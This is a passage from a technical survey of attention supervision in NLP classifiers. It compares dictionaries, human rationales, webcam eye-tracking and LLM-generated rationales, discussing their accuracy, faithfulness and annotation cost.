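With the dictionary alone, a recurrent network's accuracy rose from 84.0 to 85.1 per cent on short film reviews and from 88.1 to 89.3 per cent on long ones. Adding the counterfactual test raised it to 85.7 and 90.1 per cent. With the same 500 long reviews, rationales for individual texts still produced higher accuracy than the dictionary. But the team had individual rationales for only 500 reviews, so the refined dictionary produced higher accuracy once the network could train on 1,000 reviews or more.

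Joshi and colleagues found a similar pattern for transformers whose attention they supervised with absolute error. Accuracy on long film reviews was 89.8 per cent without rationales, 94.3 per cent with marks from two dictionaries, and 96.2 per cent with rationales for each text. They suggest that dictionaries may sometimes prevent a model from learning harder, dataset-specific cases.

In one of two tests related to faithfulness, Choi and colleagues also found that shuffling the attention weights changed predictions more often with their method than with ordinary supervision. This is weak evidence of faithfulness because the method selects words whose attention affects the prediction. It also makes the attention more concentrated, and shuffling concentrated weights has more effect.

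They then compared attention with C-Shapley, an attribution method that accounts for interactions between nearby words. On long film reviews, the KL divergence from the C-Shapley scores to attention was 52.6 without supervision, 12.7 with the dictionary and 8.9 with their full method. If the C-Shapley scores sum to 1, even attention would do better than all three, with a divergence of at most ln 180 ≈ 5.2, because the texts had at most 180 words. Much of the improvement may therefore come from avoiding weights close to zero rather than from finding the words the network uses.

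### Translating rationales into attention

Human rationales give every marked word the same importance. In *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018) train a network to convert these rationales into graded attention weights. They learn the conversion on beer reviews, where labels are plentiful, and apply it to hotel reviews, where they have only 200 labelled examples per task.

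The method first trains a classifier on the beer reviews and records its attention. A select-then-predict model supplies rationales for the same reviews, because collecting thousands from people would cost too much. A second network then learns to predict the classifier's attention to each word from the word's vector, whether the word is in the rationale, and how often it appears in rationales for the task. An extra loss makes the vectors for beer and hotel reviews hard to tell apart, so that this network can work on both. Finally, the network converts the human rationales for the 200 hotel reviews into attention targets for a new classifier.

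The table gives the new classifier's accuracy in per cent. The last row uses attention from a classifier trained on 14,000 to 150,000 labelled hotel reviews, which would not be available in practice.

| Attention targets | Location | Cleanliness | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4 | 87.0 | 87.4 |
| Human rationales | 82.1 | 87.2 | 86.4 |
| Converted rationales | 84.5 | 90.7 | 89.9 |
| Attention learned from many labels | 85.4 | 92.1 | 92.4 |

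The converted rationales were also closer to the attention in the last row, with cosine distances of 0.24 to 0.31, compared with 0.52 to 0.59 for the original human marks. Without rationales, a classifier needed 800, 3,100 and 1,900 labelled reviews to match the method on the three tasks. If a rationale doubles the cost of a label, 200 examples with rationales cost as much as 400 with labels alone, so the saving is large. But the saving relies on at least 30,000 labelled beer reviews for each aspect.

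Bao and colleagues did not test faithfulness. The distances compare the targets with another classifier's attention, and nobody checked that this attention reflected its predictions. The conversion can also transfer errors from beer to hotels. If the beer classifier attends to a word it doesn't need, the second network may learn to emphasise similar words in hotel reviews. For "not the cleanest rooms", Bao and colleagues describe attention focusing on "cleanest" and "rooms". The vector for "cleanest" may also encode "not", so the classifier can still be right, but a reader who sees "cleanest" highlighted might take it as praise.

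### Recording where people look

Eye-tracking takes less effort from annotators because they only have to read, but tracking in a laboratory costs at least as much as collecting rationales. Brandl, Eberle and colleagues therefore studied recordings from ordinary webcams (*Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*, 2024). Participants searched short passages for the answer to a question, and the researchers checked whether participants looked longest at the words of the answer.

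Human gaze matched the human marks with an average AUC between 0.59 and 0.73, depending on the language. One attribution method applied to question-answering models reached 0.67 to 0.96 on the same passages, so the models' explanations often matched the marks better than gaze did.

Some of the errors come from the equipment. In a controlled session with ten people, the webcam software located the gaze correctly 54 per cent of the time for people without glasses and 20 per cent for those with them. Other errors come from how people read. Gaze was a less accurate guide to answers near the end of a passage, perhaps because participants read everything before the answer and then stopped. People who read a passage for longer were also more likely to answer wrongly, so a long look can indicate confusion as well as importance. Training a model with an alignment loss on such data would move its attention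 towards difficult words.

Brandl and colleagues used gaze to evaluate explanations, not to train attention. They cite earlier work that found closer agreement with gaze does not necessarily make an explanation more faithful. *Gaze-Guided Learning* (2025) describes a study in which using the time people spent looking at each word improved hate speech detection, but better detection doesn't show that the model's attention is faithful.

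In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026), a large model used gaze records to write training examples for a smaller vision-language model. Treating gaze as a flexible hint gave better results than requiring the examples to follow it. After further training without gaze, the best version scored 1.15 bits per fixation for agreement with people, compared with 1.97 when one half of the human viewers was scored against the other. The flexible approach reduces the harm from irrelevant glances, but it adds the large model's errors in selecting relevant glances to the labels.

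### Rationales written by language models

A language model can mark thousands of texts for only the cost of computation. *Learning to Explain* and *LIME-LLM* (2026) describe the same procedure, in which researchers marked 30 short film reviews and 30 ungrammatical sentences by hand and used them to refine their instructions to a language model. The model then labelled each training text and highlighted the words that justified the label. On the film reviews, the chosen instructions had a precision of 0.58 against human marks, so people had not marked about four in ten of the highlighted words. Recall was 0.77 and F1 was 0.66. On the ungrammatical sentences, F1 was 0.88. If the researchers calculated these scores on the same examples they used to choose the instructions, agreement on new texts is probably lower.

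The filter keeps a rationale only if the language model's label matches the dataset's. This removes many rationales for wrong answers, but it also removes difficult texts, where human rationales might help most. When the model and the dataset share a wrong label, the filter keeps a rationale for the wrong answer.

A model can give a correct label with a bad rationale. In *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B predicted grammatical features of languages from written evidence and explained its answers. Its F1 score was 0.915 on 180 questions, but human judges found that, on average, 20.9 per cent of its explanations contradicted the evidence. The judges agreed only moderately about contradictions (κ = 0.415). These were written explanations rather than highlights, but they suggest that discarding rationales with incorrect labels would still leave many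 bad ones.

*X-MuTeST* combines human and machine labels for hate speech. It first trains attention on human rationales, then instead on the words that score highest under its own attribution method, which uses a language model. The second stage could bring attention closer to what the classifier uses if the attribution method is accurate, but it could also train attention towards a shortcut if the classifier relies on one.

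Agreement with human marks doesn't show that attention trained on machine-written rationales is faithful, because the language model has no access to the classifier's computation. A team that uses such rationales can still spend part of its budget checking them. At the film-review price, having people mark 100 texts costs about $71. If 21 per cent of the machine's rationales are bad, a sample of that size estimates the rate with a standard error of four percentage points. The annotators should mark the texts before they see the machine's version, so that it doesn't influence them.
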